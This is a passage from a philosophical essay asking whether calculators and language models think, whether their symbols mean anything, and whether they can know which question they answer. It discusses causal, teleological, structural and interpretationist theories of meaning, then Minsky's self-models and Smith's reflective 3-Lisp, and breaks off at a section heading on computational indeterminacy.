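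Hauser later drew much the same distinction when he wrote that nobody thinks a program stored on a disk and not running has thoughts. But the distinction implies that MiniCal thinks, which is hard to accept because MiniCal needs only a button that lights up a 5 and could work like a doorbell. We could also fit MicroCal with a spring that turns the card over when someone presses a lever. MicroCal would then be a moving device, but it's hard to believe that the spring would make it think.

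A stricter rule would require the device to give different answers to different sums. Cal Jr. would pass, since it would have shown 9 if someone had typed 4 and 5. MiniCal and the card with the spring would fail, because each can give only one answer. This rule keeps the idea that calculating is a process and explains why MiniCal seems so doubtful. Passing still doesn't prove that Cal Jr. thinks, and Searle would say that Cal Jr. merely produces a greater variety of symbols.

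Rapaport doesn't expect a sharp boundary. He compares the problem to asking whether viruses are alive. Humans and amoebae clearly are, but viruses and crystals are harder to classify. People once thought life required a vital spirit, and later learned that it is very complex chemistry.

### The cat and the lake

Rapaport concludes that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end and pocket calculators nearer the other. Hauser replies that this fits badly with the claim that "think" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but both contain water in the same sense. Similarly, Hauser has more mental abilities than his cat, Mary Jane, and she has more than his calculator, Cal, but he sees no reason to suppose that "think" changes meaning from one to the next.

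The cat is also a problem for the Turing test. If thinking in the full sense means being able to pass the test, then cats, dogs, chimpanzees and porpoises don't think in the sense that people do. Descartes might have welcomed this result, but Searle attributes minds to cats and even frogs. Hauser says that whoever claims a word is ambiguous has to prove it, and he quotes Searle in support: "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity."

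Hauser is right that a difference in degree doesn't by itself make a word ambiguous. But some words apply only above a certain amount. "Rich" has a single meaning, yet a person with one dollar isn't even slightly rich. If "thinks" works like "contains water", one mental ability is enough and Cal thinks, but if it works like "is rich", Cal might have a mental ability and still not think. The example of the cat doesn't settle which comparison is right, because a cat can see, hear, want things and remember where the food is, so a threshold could be low enough to include cats and still exclude Cal. Hauser would again ask where the threshold is and why, and Rapaport doesn't say. But not everyone with a dollar is rich, even though we can't say exactly how much money makes someone rich either.

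The comparison with water also limits what Hauser can conclude. The lake and the glass contain water in the same sense, but a ferry can cross only the lake. Even if Cal thinks in the same sense as a person, it may lack most of a person's abilities, including the ability to know what a question is about.

### What Cal would know

If Hauser is right that Cal thinks when someone presses 6, the multiplication key and 7, then it is thinking at most that six times seven is 42. It would be thinking the same thing whether the user was measuring a floor or adding up a bill. The connections that Hauser and Rapaport suggest to give Cal's numerals a meaning involve only its keys, display and internal workings, so none of them connects Cal with floors or prices.

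This is no reason to deny that Cal calculates. A teacher who wants to know the area of the classroom floor might hand a pupil a slip of paper with "6 × 7" on it. The pupil writes 42 without knowing why the teacher asked. The pupil has still calculated, so calculating doesn't require knowing what the result is for. Asking whether Cal knows the teacher's purpose also respects Hauser's rule, because people often pass this test and we can usually check by asking them. So someone can accept all of Hauser's argument and still deny that Cal knows which question its sum is meant to answer.

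In a 1997 paper, Hauser describes a cherry farmer who keeps accounts on a spreadsheet, and argues that the program does much the same job as an accountant would. Some philosophers hold that what a person's words refer to can depend on other people in the community, including experts. If so, Hauser says, whatever makes the accountant's sums about the farm's debts also seems to make the spreadsheet's sums about them. By the same reasoning, Cal's 42 could be about the shopkeeper's bill. But even a person can do a sum about something without knowing what question it answers. If the farmer gave the accountant a column of unlabelled figures, the total would still be about the farm's debts because of the arrangement between them, even if the accountant took the figures for crop yields.

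It is also doubtful whether Cal knows that it is answering "What is six times seven?" Hauser says that a person who followed Cal's procedure by hand would be calculating. But we could give that person rules for replacing rows of ones and zeros with other rows, without telling them that the marks stood for numbers. They would follow the rules just as Searle does in the Chinese room, and might think they were making a pattern for a carpet. If they are calculating, then someone can calculate without knowing even the narrow question. If they aren't, then following Cal's procedure isn't enough for calculating, and Hauser loses one of his reasons for saying that Cal calculates.

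Hauser could say that such a person knows what they are multiplying without being aware of it. He similarly thinks that the man in the Chinese room might understand Chinese unconsciously, and that the man's sense of not understanding shouldn't outweigh his excellent replies. This is harder to believe about the person with the ones and zeros, who couldn't use the result to price six items or even say that it was a number. Rapaport has a simpler answer. He says that if he had never learned to add and someone taught him which calculator buttons to press, he would be adding whenever he pressed them, but could still truthfully say that he didn't know how to add.

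## The view that a machine's symbols can have a meaning of their own

If a calculator's symbols mean numbers only because people read them that way, the calculator can't even know that it is multiplying. Several philosophers have tried to say how a state could have a meaning that doesn't depend on a reader. Most wanted to explain how brain activity can be about a fly or a city, using only the kinds of facts that scientists study, such as causes, histories and structures. Machines have causes, histories and structures too, so we can apply the same theories to them.

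### What brings the symbol about

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody sees it. Dretske, who denied that calculators add, built his positive theory of meaning on examples like this. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition. A state carries the information that something is so if, under suitable background conditions,

P(it is so, given the state) = 1.

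When someone presses the 6 key on a working calculator, its circuits enter a state that nothing else produces, so that state carries the information that someone pressed the 6 key. It doesn't carry the information that the 6 is a length. If the owner uses the calculator half the time for floors and half for bills, the probability that the 6 is a length is one half, and looking at the circuits doesn't change that. It is also hard to see how the state could be about the number six on this theory, since numbers don't cause anything.

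A language model has most of its contact with the world through text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's internal states during training. Goldstein and Levinstein think a long causal chain like this may be enough for meaning. People rely on such chains too. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that our only links with Aristotle run through texts and testimony, yet we can think about him.

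An experiment with the board game Othello provides some evidence that a model's states carry information about more than words. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But it might have learned the rules and worked out the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. So the researchers altered the activity that the probe had used, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model itself was using information about the board.

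The main objection to causal theories is that they make mistakes hard to explain. Suppose I see a mule painted to look like a zebra and think "zebra". If my thought means whatever causes it, it means "zebra or painted mule", so I made no mistake. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, explains that on the received view a genuine representation must be able to get things wrong, which smoke, as a sign of fire, cannot do.

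Dretske replied that a state gets its meaning during a period of learning. Afterwards it can occur when what it means is absent, and then it is mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied instead that painted mules make us think "zebra" only because zebras do, while zebras would make us think it even if there were no painted mules. Dretske's reply suits a language model better than a calculator, because the model is trained and the calculator never learns.

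### What the symbol is for

A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, even if dirt often sets off this response. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain the mistake by the frog's history. Its ancestors survived because the response caught flies, so the response is for catching flies. On this kind of theory, a state means what evolution or learning selected it to track.

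A heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't about blood, so meaning requires more than a function. Millikan adds that the state must perform its function by corresponding to something. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar, and it works because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. If there is no nectar at the location the dance indicates, the dance is wrong.

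Engineers chose a calculator's circuits because they make the display show the right product. The state produced by pressing 6 therefore has the function of representing six, and a faulty calculator that shows 43 gives the wrong answer. Critics will object that the state has this function only because engineers and customers wanted it to, so its meaning is derived. Dennett replies that natural selection gave us our purposes in much the same way. Even if he is right, the calculator's history gives its states no special connection with floors or bills, because the engineers designed the circuits to multiply for anyone.

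Language models have a history of selection as well. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make its predictions more accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with evolution. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and the adjustments are not, because both processes set a standard for success and failure.

One objection is that training selects the model for predicting words, so its states have the function of tracking words and not the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means of predicting words. A model would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it represented some physics. The frog is a similar case, because natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, and catching flies was one way of doing that.

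Grindrod is more doubtful. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. A model trained on text in this language would probably still learn to predict it well, so learning to predict text doesn't seem to give a model the function of representing the world. His example shows that a model can sometimes predict text without tracking anything beyond it. But many of the patterns in a physics textbook exist because of how the physical world behaves, and a model might predict those patterns by tracking that behaviour.

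The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that a model could get the right function from later training, in which people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal step should make the difference, since models were already impressive without it. This objection has weakened since 2024, because developers have come to rely much more on later training, including rewards for solving problems correctly.

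### Words that inherit their meaning

Grindrod argues that language models don't meet plausible conditions for having thoughts about the world, but that their words could have meaning anyway.

Millikan also has a theory of language, in which people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A statement keeps this function even when nobody believes it, just as a frog's tongue is still for catching flies when it misses. A particular statement gets its meaning from the history of use behind it, and the speaker doesn't need to have any specific thought at the time.

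This history must help explain why the words appeared. If an ant crawling over sand traces the shape of a sentence, its marks mean nothing, because the resemblance is a coincidence. Grindrod also excludes a very simple program that chooses each word based only on the word before it. A language model analyses a very large record of how people have used words, and he thinks it picks up on the factors that led people to use them. Those factors help explain why the model produces a word, so the word keeps its meaning.

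Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans distinguished people who keep a name connected with its bearer, because they can meet and recognise the bearer, from people who only pick up the name and the information that goes with it. All of us are in the second group when we talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are always in the second group, so they depend on people to connect names with their bearers but still use names to refer.

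Much the same seems true of a calculator's display. It shows "42" because engineers copied the numerals people already used and wanted them to keep representing numbers. If history can give a chatbot's words meaning, it can probably give the calculator's "42" meaning too, whatever we think about the circuits.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that this gives the words a meaning without giving the machine any thoughts. Grindrod could accept that, because his claim is only about the words. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same distinction using the example of someone who knows no French but says French sentences aloud by copying the sounds. Whether the sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether the speaker has beliefs and desires. Such a person could read out a French price list and state the price of the cheese correctly without knowing that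 they had mentioned cheese.

### What the symbols' structure matches

Robert Cummins thinks that an adding machine represents numbers because it adds, more than the other way around. To decide whether it adds, he asks only whether some interpretation of its symbols makes its answers correct, so we don't have to find out first what the symbols mean.

In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins imagines that someone has mislabelled a machine's buttons and crossed the wires to its display. We would say that the display was scrambled, and he argues that this makes sense only if the states have a meaning in the machine that can differ from what the labels ordinarily mean. So he has an answer to Dretske's example of a calculator with colour names in place of digits. On his account, the calculator would still be adding, but we would have to work out which colour stood for which number.

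A calculator easily meets this condition, and so do some language models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned to add as we do on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The researchers examined the network's workings and found that it placed the numbers around a circle and added by moving around it.

Patel and Pavlick found something similar with colours in GPT-3, an earlier model trained only on text. They gave it examples that matched the names of reds with their numerical computer codes. The model could then match names and codes for blues, which suggests that its internal states for the colours were related to one another in much the same way as the colours themselves.

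Egan objects that "mappings are cheap". The calculator's states correspond to numbers, but also to anything else that multiplies in the same way, including prices, areas and distances. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't settle which of several matching things a state is about, and think we would also need another condition, such as a causal one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that two models can have similarly structured internal states even though the models respond to different features of their input.

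One reply is to accept fewer mappings. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, compares a device that works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens with one that looks up the answer in a stored table. He says normally only the first is a multiplier, because someone has to work out the products before building the second. This excludes some devices, but it doesn't distinguish the shop case from the floor case, because adding four sevens works equally well for dollars and square metres.

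In a bolder reply, Cummins compares the calculator's states to a scientist's equation, which may describe one system well and another less well. Asking which of the two the equation really represents would be a misunderstanding. He also says that this kind of representation is very different from the aboutness of thoughts. So his theory gives the calculator symbols for numbers, but he doesn't claim that it gives the calculator thoughts about them.

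Egan uses an example from research on movement to show how little we can learn about a computation's subject from its mathematics. To reach for an object, the brain has to work out how far and in which direction the hand must move, and on one theory it does this by subtracting the hand's position from the object's. A sailor who knew where the ship and a buried treasure were relative to home could use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure. Someone who knew only the mathematics couldn't tell whether it was being used for hands or ships.

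Dietrich offers one way a symbol can mean something to the machine itself. To evaluate "x + 1", a program must first look up what x stands for and find, say, the numeral "6". What the program does next depends on what x stands for, so x has a meaning for the program as well as for us. Dietrich points out that this meaning is the numeral "6", whereas we take x to mean the number six. Looking up x shows that the machine does more than sort symbols by their shapes, but Searle could still say that it has only found another symbol.

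### What reading predicts best

People who play against a chess program often say that it wants to protect its queen. This helps them predict its next move, whereas a description of its circuits would be too long to use. They are taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they are the best explanation of it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

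A calculator is at best a marginal case of something with beliefs and desires. We could say that it wants to display correct products and believes that six times seven is 42, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the fact that it multiplies.

Dennett uses a vending machine to show how an interpretation can change while the machine stays the same. When its owners move it from the United States to Panama, its job changes, so the state that was about quarters is now about balboas.

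Suppose a sailor puts a quarter into the machine while it is still at sea. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which of the two coins the machine's state is about, even though it may seem that it must be about one of them.

Language models are better candidates for having beliefs and desires than vending machines. Goldstein and Levinstein consider programs that use a language model to write software. Such a program may divide a job into parts, write some code, test it and change its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that the program believes one of the files contains an error and wants to fix it.

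They also see several problems. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to find a stable set of goals. The user supplies the goals, and many of these programs start each session with no memory of the last one. The lack of memory is probably the least serious problem, since a program can save notes for later. In reply to the problem of stability, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires is still an open question.

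A more general objection is that a useful description can be false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. An interpretationist would reply that having a belief just is behaving in ways best explained by attributing that belief, so there is no further fact for the description to get wrong. Anyone who agrees with Searle that a system can give perfect replies without understanding will reject this.

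If the interpretationists are right, a machine could have beliefs about which question someone is asking. Suppose a user gives a chatbot two lengths and asks for their product, and the chatbot asks whether the room is L-shaped. If it keeps making remarks that would help only someone measuring a floor, the best explanation may be that it believes the user is measuring one. We have no similar reason to attribute such a belief to the calculator.

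### Do a language model's words mean anything?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank tells her that 550 represents how creditworthy she is, and Lucie wants to know what makes it mean that. The bank shows her the program's calculations, but they are only long lists of numbers.

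Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies partly in how SmartCredit came to be. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and with different data the same program could have learned to predict people's politics or favourite films. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. What an AI system's output is about depends on facts outside the system, such as its causal history.
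2. Existing theories of this kind are about human speakers, and include conditions that matter only for humans.
3. We should replace those conditions with more general ones that other systems could meet.
4. AI systems can meet the more general conditions.
5. So their outputs can be about things.

Under one of the general conditions they propose, an AI system can use a name to refer to something if that thing is the main causal source of a body of information the system received in training. The system doesn't also have to intend to refer to it.

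Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the opposite conclusion from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these attitudes.
3. So the words they produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story about Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still say that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. They argue that all words are like this to some extent, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages.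 In Britain "There is something in the boot" may be about a car, and in Canada it is about footwear. Something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply.

The speaker doesn't have to think about conventions to do this. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that a thought containing one of them leads her to speak.

To support the second premise, they argue that a language model has nothing like these two concepts. It converts "bat" into the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket, and it learns only which codes tend to follow which others. The same kind of network could just as well process proteins or brain scans.

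The point about codes is weaker than it looks. Grindrod explains that a model begins with one code for a word but then adjusts it repeatedly to fit the surrounding words. By the time the model produces its next word, its internal state for "bat" in a sentence about caves can be quite different from its state for "bat" in a sentence about cricket. If that difference affects what the model writes, as the altered squares did in the Othello experiment, it serves some of the same functions as Sita's concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that both states are still only about other words. They would then need to show that every theory of how internal states can be about the world fails for language models.

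They have a better argument against the proposal about causal sources. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information about that name in a model's training, the proposal seems to imply that the name refers to the boxer even when the model gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever would need a condition that also considered where the information in the current conversation came from.

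If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. When someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and the answer includes the word "bats", that person takes the word to mean the animals because that makes the answer relevant.

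Other philosophers have compared language models with photocopiers, which produce meaningful copies of books without having any intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves what the author wrote, while a language model writes new text. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but whose words have very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would probably end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same sentences, so they conclude that the model isn't responding to meanings. Even if they are right, Cappelen and Dever could still say that the sentences mean different things in the two communities. Dennett similarly says that his vending machine's states mean different things in the two countries, although it works the same way in both.

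Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models represent the world, which they treat as a separate question from whether the models' words have meaning. One of the three challenges they answer is that a system exposed only to text cannot connect its words with anything else. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on different islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them describes a new catapult, the octopus has never seen anything like it and doesn't know how to respond. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus can represent, but suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was causing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many models now take in images as well as text.

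Another objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat statistical patterns because their training rewards only prediction. Defenders of the view answer this partly with the point about physics textbooks. The last objection is that models only memorise. The network that added on a clock did memorise at first, and got the sums it had practised right but most new ones wrong. With more training, it found its general method and could do the new sums too. The Othello model played just as well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

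These replies make it hard to claim that language models represent only words. They don't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise, which is about what gives words meaning. But someone who accepts that premise now needs a stronger reason to deny that models could have the right attitudes than the fact that they work by predicting text.

Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about the number 550, SmartCredit may know nothing about why anyone wanted it. Lucie needed a mortgage, but if she had asked for her score out of curiosity, the same information about her would have produced the same 550. Similarly, if someone types only "What is six times seven?", a chatbot's states might be about six, seven and multiplication without being about the user's floor. A person who received that message wouldn't know about the floor either, but could realise that they didn't know why someone was asking.

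## The view that knowing the question requires self-reflection

According to the last of the four views, a system knows which question it is answering only if it can represent that question as its own task and use that representation in what it does.

Part of this view comes from Rapaport's remark, in his exchange with Hauser, that the calculator Cal can't set its own problems or interpret its own output. He thought a computer with a full theory of arithmetic could do both, and that nobody could then object that its symbols meant something only to us. He admitted this was debatable.

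Rapaport was describing what it would take for a machine to think in the full sense that people do, but we can use his condition more narrowly to decide whether a machine knows what question it is answering. If Cal could interpret 42 as the product of six and seven, and explain why 43 would be wrong, we would have some reason to say that it knew it was multiplying. But to know that it was working out the floor area of a room, Cal would also have to know something about rooms, which a theory of arithmetic doesn't cover.

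### What the system would have to be able to do

Suppose a host invites 5 friends and 7 colleagues to dinner and adds the numbers to find out how many guests to expect. The table compares what we would expect the host to be able to do with what Pruss's three-line adding program does.

| Ability | Host | Adding program |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | "How many places should I lay?" | Contains nothing about the question |
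| Say what would count as a wrong answer | Any number below 7, since 7 colleagues are coming | Prints whatever sum it gets |
| Tell the question apart from another that needs the same sum | Knows that this isn't the weight of 5 kilos and 7 kilos of potatoes | Runs in the same way for both |
| Notice when the procedure doesn't fit | Remembers that 2 of the friends are also colleagues, and expects 10 | Prints 12 |
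| Pose a new question | "How many chairs do I need to borrow?" | Stops |

The program fails every test, but a programmer could easily make it look better. One extra line would make it print "How many places should I lay?" before each sum, though it would print the same question for someone adding up weights of potatoes. Another line could check the sum by subtracting 7 from 12 to see whether 5 was left. This would catch a mistake in the arithmetic, but not if two guests had been counted twice.

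A better program would take in the two lists of names, remove any duplicates, and print 10. But suppose the host holds separate dinners for friends and colleagues and wants to know how many meals to cook altogether. The lists are the same, but now 12 is right, because two people will eat twice. The program can't determine when to remove the duplicates unless something in it represents which of these questions the host is asking.

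The host doesn't have to exercise all these abilities while adding. People often add while thinking about something else, and still know what they are adding if someone interrupts them. The last ability also seems less important than the others, since a clerk who never thinks of a new question may still understand what a customer has asked. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gives a reason to include it in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), which is that solving a really hard problem requires breaking it down into problems one can solve, so inventing problems is part of solving them. This is true of hard problems, but adding 5 and 7 isn't a hard problem. Telling the question apart from others and noticing when the procedure doesn't fit are better tests, because they depend on what the sum is for.

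Minsky also thought that no single definition could capture what a number means to someone, including Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's definition of five as the set of all sets with five members. A person can tell that there are three things by counting them, by matching them with a standard set of three, or by seeing them as a pair and one more, and can switch methods when one fails. In a later version of the essay, Minsky called for programs that know what numbers mean as well as how to add and subtract them. The adding program has only one way of dealing with numbers, whereas a host who doubts that 12 is right can picture the table and count the people around it.

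### Minsky's partial self-models

People sometimes argue that a computer can't be aware of anything because there is no self inside it to be aware. Minsky replied that an inner self wouldn't explain how people understand things either. If understanding required someone inside the head to do it, that person would need another person inside them, and so on. He suggested that a self is a "sketchy little model of the mind inside the mind".

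Minsky thought programmers could give a machine a model of itself in stages. They would first build networks of common-sense knowledge, then networks of knowledge about those networks, and finally small networks that represented a simplified theory of the whole system. He saw no paradox in this as long as nobody expected the model to be complete. A machine can't in general predict exactly what it will do, because it would have to compute faster than it can. He compared the self to the head of a giant corporation, who can work only from summaries.

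Minsky also thought that such a model would be useful. A robot shouldn't start a long project unless it knows itself well enough to be fairly sure it will stay "interested" until the end. To learn how to solve a new kind of problem, it might need a rough idea of how it already solved easier ones. When most programs of the time failed, they just went back to an earlier decision and tried something else, whereas a person tries to understand what went wrong. Minsky suspected, but didn't prove, that any problem solver able to adapt to major changes must have some sort of model of itself.

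If he was right that a rough model is enough, the self-reflection requirement is less demanding than it may sound. The host needs to know that they are counting guests and that they are doing so by adding the two lists, but they don't need to know how their brain adds 5 and 7.

But a self-model can leave out the task. A robot might know that it is good at sums and that its battery will last two hours, without knowing whether it is counting guests or weighing potatoes. The model can also be wrong. Minsky thought that people make up much of what they believe they discover by looking into their own minds. A machine might likewise represent itself as adding when it is multiplying. The self-model can give the machine knowledge of what it is doing only if it is reliably connected to what the machine does.

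### Smith's reflective Lisp

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith worked out one way to make this connection. To see why it matters, suppose the adding program has a note in its memory, "operation: add", that no other part of the program uses. Even when the note is accurate, it has no effect on what the program does. If we change it to "operation: multiply" and type 5 and 7, the program still prints 12. If we instead rewrite the program to multiply, the note still contains the word "add".

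Now suppose the program reads the note to select which operation to carry out, and updates the note whenever it changes operation. If we change the note to "multiply", the program prints 35. Any other part of the program can also read the note to identify the current operation.

Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, calls this a causal connection and argues that it has to run in both directions. He describes falling into a river while canoeing and working out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. To work this out, he has to remember what he was doing just before he fell in, and for the conclusion to be useful, it has to change how he paddles next time. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares this to a magic kingdom where people could automatically get a recipe from a cake and a cake from a recipe.

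Smith built these connections into 3-Lisp, his version of the programming language Lisp. Programs in Lisp have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can examine another. Programmers had already written Lisp programs that model how Lisp runs a program, but these models have no causal connection with the system they describe. For example, the model keeps running when the program inside it reaches an instruction to quit.

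A 3-Lisp program can call a special procedure that receives a description of the run at that moment. The description includes the "environment", which records what each name stands for, and the "continuation", which represents what remains to be done after the current step. The procedure can inspect or replace either one, then let the run continue.

One of Smith's examples amounts to working out

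2 + 3 × (4 ÷ (x − 1))

when x is 1. If the program carried on as usual, it would have to divide by zero. Instead, it checks whether x is 1, and if so it calls a procedure named "punt" with the number 15. This procedure discards the continuation in which the division and the multiplication are still waiting. It then takes up an earlier continuation in which the only remaining step is to add 2, so the result is 17. If the continuation were only a disconnected description, discarding it would make no difference and the program would still try to divide by zero.

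A procedure that uses a description of a run is itself being run, and another procedure could describe that second run. Smith therefore defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of levels, each running the level below. A real computer can still run it, because only a finite number of levels at the bottom ever differ from the rest.

3-Lisp shows that a program can have a self-description that guides what it does, but the description leaves out what the procedure is for. If the host's sum were running in 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure could find out that the program was about to add 5 and 7 and then print the result, but it would find nothing about guests. Smith says that a system can describe itself only in terms of some theory, and the theory built into 3-Lisp is about how Lisp runs programs. He also points out that nothing in 3-Lisp makes a statement. A program can set x to 3 or test whether x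 is 3, but it can't state that x is 3, so it couldn't state that it was adding either.

His larger aim was a system that could reason about its subject and about its own reasoning in the same language. He imagined a program for repairing electronic circuits. If someone told it to check the capacitors first because they break down more often than resistors, it would change the order of its checks. Such a program would be closer to the host who realises that two names are on both lists, because a fact about the subject would change how it did the task.

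### The regress objection

Suppose the adding program prints "I am adding" before it prints 12. Pruss argued that nothing about the program determines which question 12 is the answer to, and he could say the same about the new sentence, which is another string of characters that means something only because an English speaker reads it. If the program also prints "By adding, I mean finding the sum of two numbers", someone has to interpret that sentence too.

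*The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984), a set of lecture notes for a course on 3-Lisp, argues similarly that writing a language's grammar on one sheet and an account of what its expressions mean on another produces "two pieces of paper, both of them with syntax on them". The notes also say that a computer can correctly reply that 3 equals 1 + 2 without, "so to speak, knowing it", much as Searle said about "2 plus 2".

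Smith, in *Computational Reflections*, a much later book manuscript, shows how hard it is for a program even to express what its own symbols mean. Suppose someone extended Lisp so that it could state facts, and wanted it to state that the numeral 3 represents the number three. The natural way to write this would be

(REPRESENTS '3 3)

where the quotation mark shows that the first 3 is the numeral itself. But when Lisp evaluates a quoted numeral, it returns the numeral without the quotation mark. Both terms then become 3, and the statement becomes the false claim that 3 represents itself. People reading the program can easily keep the numeral and the number apart. A system that is supposed to represent its own workings can't leave this to its readers.

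One reply to the regress objection is that the objection concerns what the program prints, whereas the view requires a representation that guides what the program does. When the note in its memory changes from "add" to "multiply", the program prints 35 whether or not anyone reads the note. Smith makes a similar distinction in his thesis. He accepts that people supply the meaning of a computer's symbols, but says the causal connection between a description and the part of the machine it describes must be inside the machine. Otherwise the description would not affect what the machine did.

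This gives a machine's descriptions of itself an advantage over its descriptions of other things. Smith says that if his home computer told him that a friend's farm was on the west coast of Scotland, it wouldn't know what or where Scotland was. The computer has access to its own procedures but not to Scotland, so it is easier to see how one of its symbols could be about a procedure without anyone's help. Smith didn't claim this much. He took no position on whether computers can think, and said that the meaning of their symbols was still derived from people.

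Self-reflection alone can't explain how a machine could represent its task as counting the host's guests, because the guests, like Scotland, are outside the machine. A supporter of the view would also need a theory of how symbols come to be about things in the world, such as one based on the symbols' causes or history.

Another reply is that the objection would apply to people too, as a commenter said of Pruss's argument. If the host's thought that they were counting guests needed a further thought to interpret it, the host could never know what they were doing, for the same reason that Minsky's inner selves explain nothing. So some representations must have meaning without further interpretation. Perhaps the host's thought is about guests partly because it leads them to cross out duplicate names. Searle would answer that a program could cross out names without understanding anything. He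 may be right, but that answer relies on his argument that no program is enough for understanding, not on the regress.

If the regress objection succeeds, a machine could describe its own task and still not know what it was doing. That is consistent with the view, which holds that a system must be able to reflect on its task to know its question, but allows that reflection may not be enough. The objection doesn't show that a machine could know what it was doing without representing its task at all.

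### The overreach objection

Hauser's cat, Mary Jane, knows where her food bowl is, presumably without thinking about her own reasoning. Young children also know many things before they can explain how they know them or what they were trying to find out. If knowledge required self-reflection, it seems we would have to deny that the cat and the children know these things.

The best reply is that knowing an answer is different from knowing which question it answers, and the view requires self-reflection only for the latter. Suppose a caterer phones the host and asks how many people are coming. The line is so bad that the host can't make out the question, but guesses what it was and says "Ten." The host knew that ten people were coming and gave the right answer, but doesn't know what the caterer asked. Similarly, Mary Jane can know where her bowl is without knowing that this answers the question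 "Where is the bowl?"

This reply may not work if Schaffer is right that the question is part of what one knows. Mary Jane would then have to grasp the question of where her bowl is to know the answer. If she can grasp it without self-reflection, she is a counterexample to the view. If she can't, we have to say she doesn't know where her bowl is, which is hard to believe. So a supporter of the view has good reason to reject Schaffer's account, or to say that grasping a question in his sense requires less than knowing that one is answering it.

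Children are a harder case, because people do ask them questions. Suppose a father asks his small daughter how many spoons are on the table. She points to each one, says "one, two, three", and answers "Three." She seems to know what he asked, though she may be unable to say what her task was and has no theory of how she counts.

The view would be too strong if it required the child to have such a theory. It is more plausible if she can show the abilities in what she does as well as in what she says. Minsky points out that counting correctly means touching each thing exactly once. If the child realises that she has touched a spoon twice and starts again, she is keeping track of her task and correcting herself, even if she never thinks of herself as a thinker.

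This weaker requirement is also easier for machines to meet. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver. As Minsky describes it, the program compared the current situation with the goal and then chose a method for reducing the difference. So it represented its goal and acted on that representation. If that were enough, at least one program would have known what it was trying to find out by the end of the 1950s.

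The child can also tell one question from another. If there are also three forks on the table, she leaves them out when she counts the spoons. If her father then asks how many forks there are, she counts the forks. She says "one, two, three" and answers "Three" as before, but she points to different things because she knows he has asked a different question.

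## Does anything in the machine settle which question it answers?

The child counts different things when her father asks about forks instead of spoons, but Pruss's adding program runs the same way whatever its user wants to know, so he held that only the user settles which question it answers. A calculator might still answer a narrower question, such as "What is six times seven?", regardless of what its user wants to know, but only if it is really multiplying. Several philosophers doubt that the physical facts always settle whether it is. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) describes cases in which a machine could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which. Even a complete physical description of such a machine would not settle which function it computes.

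### A gate that computes AND or OR

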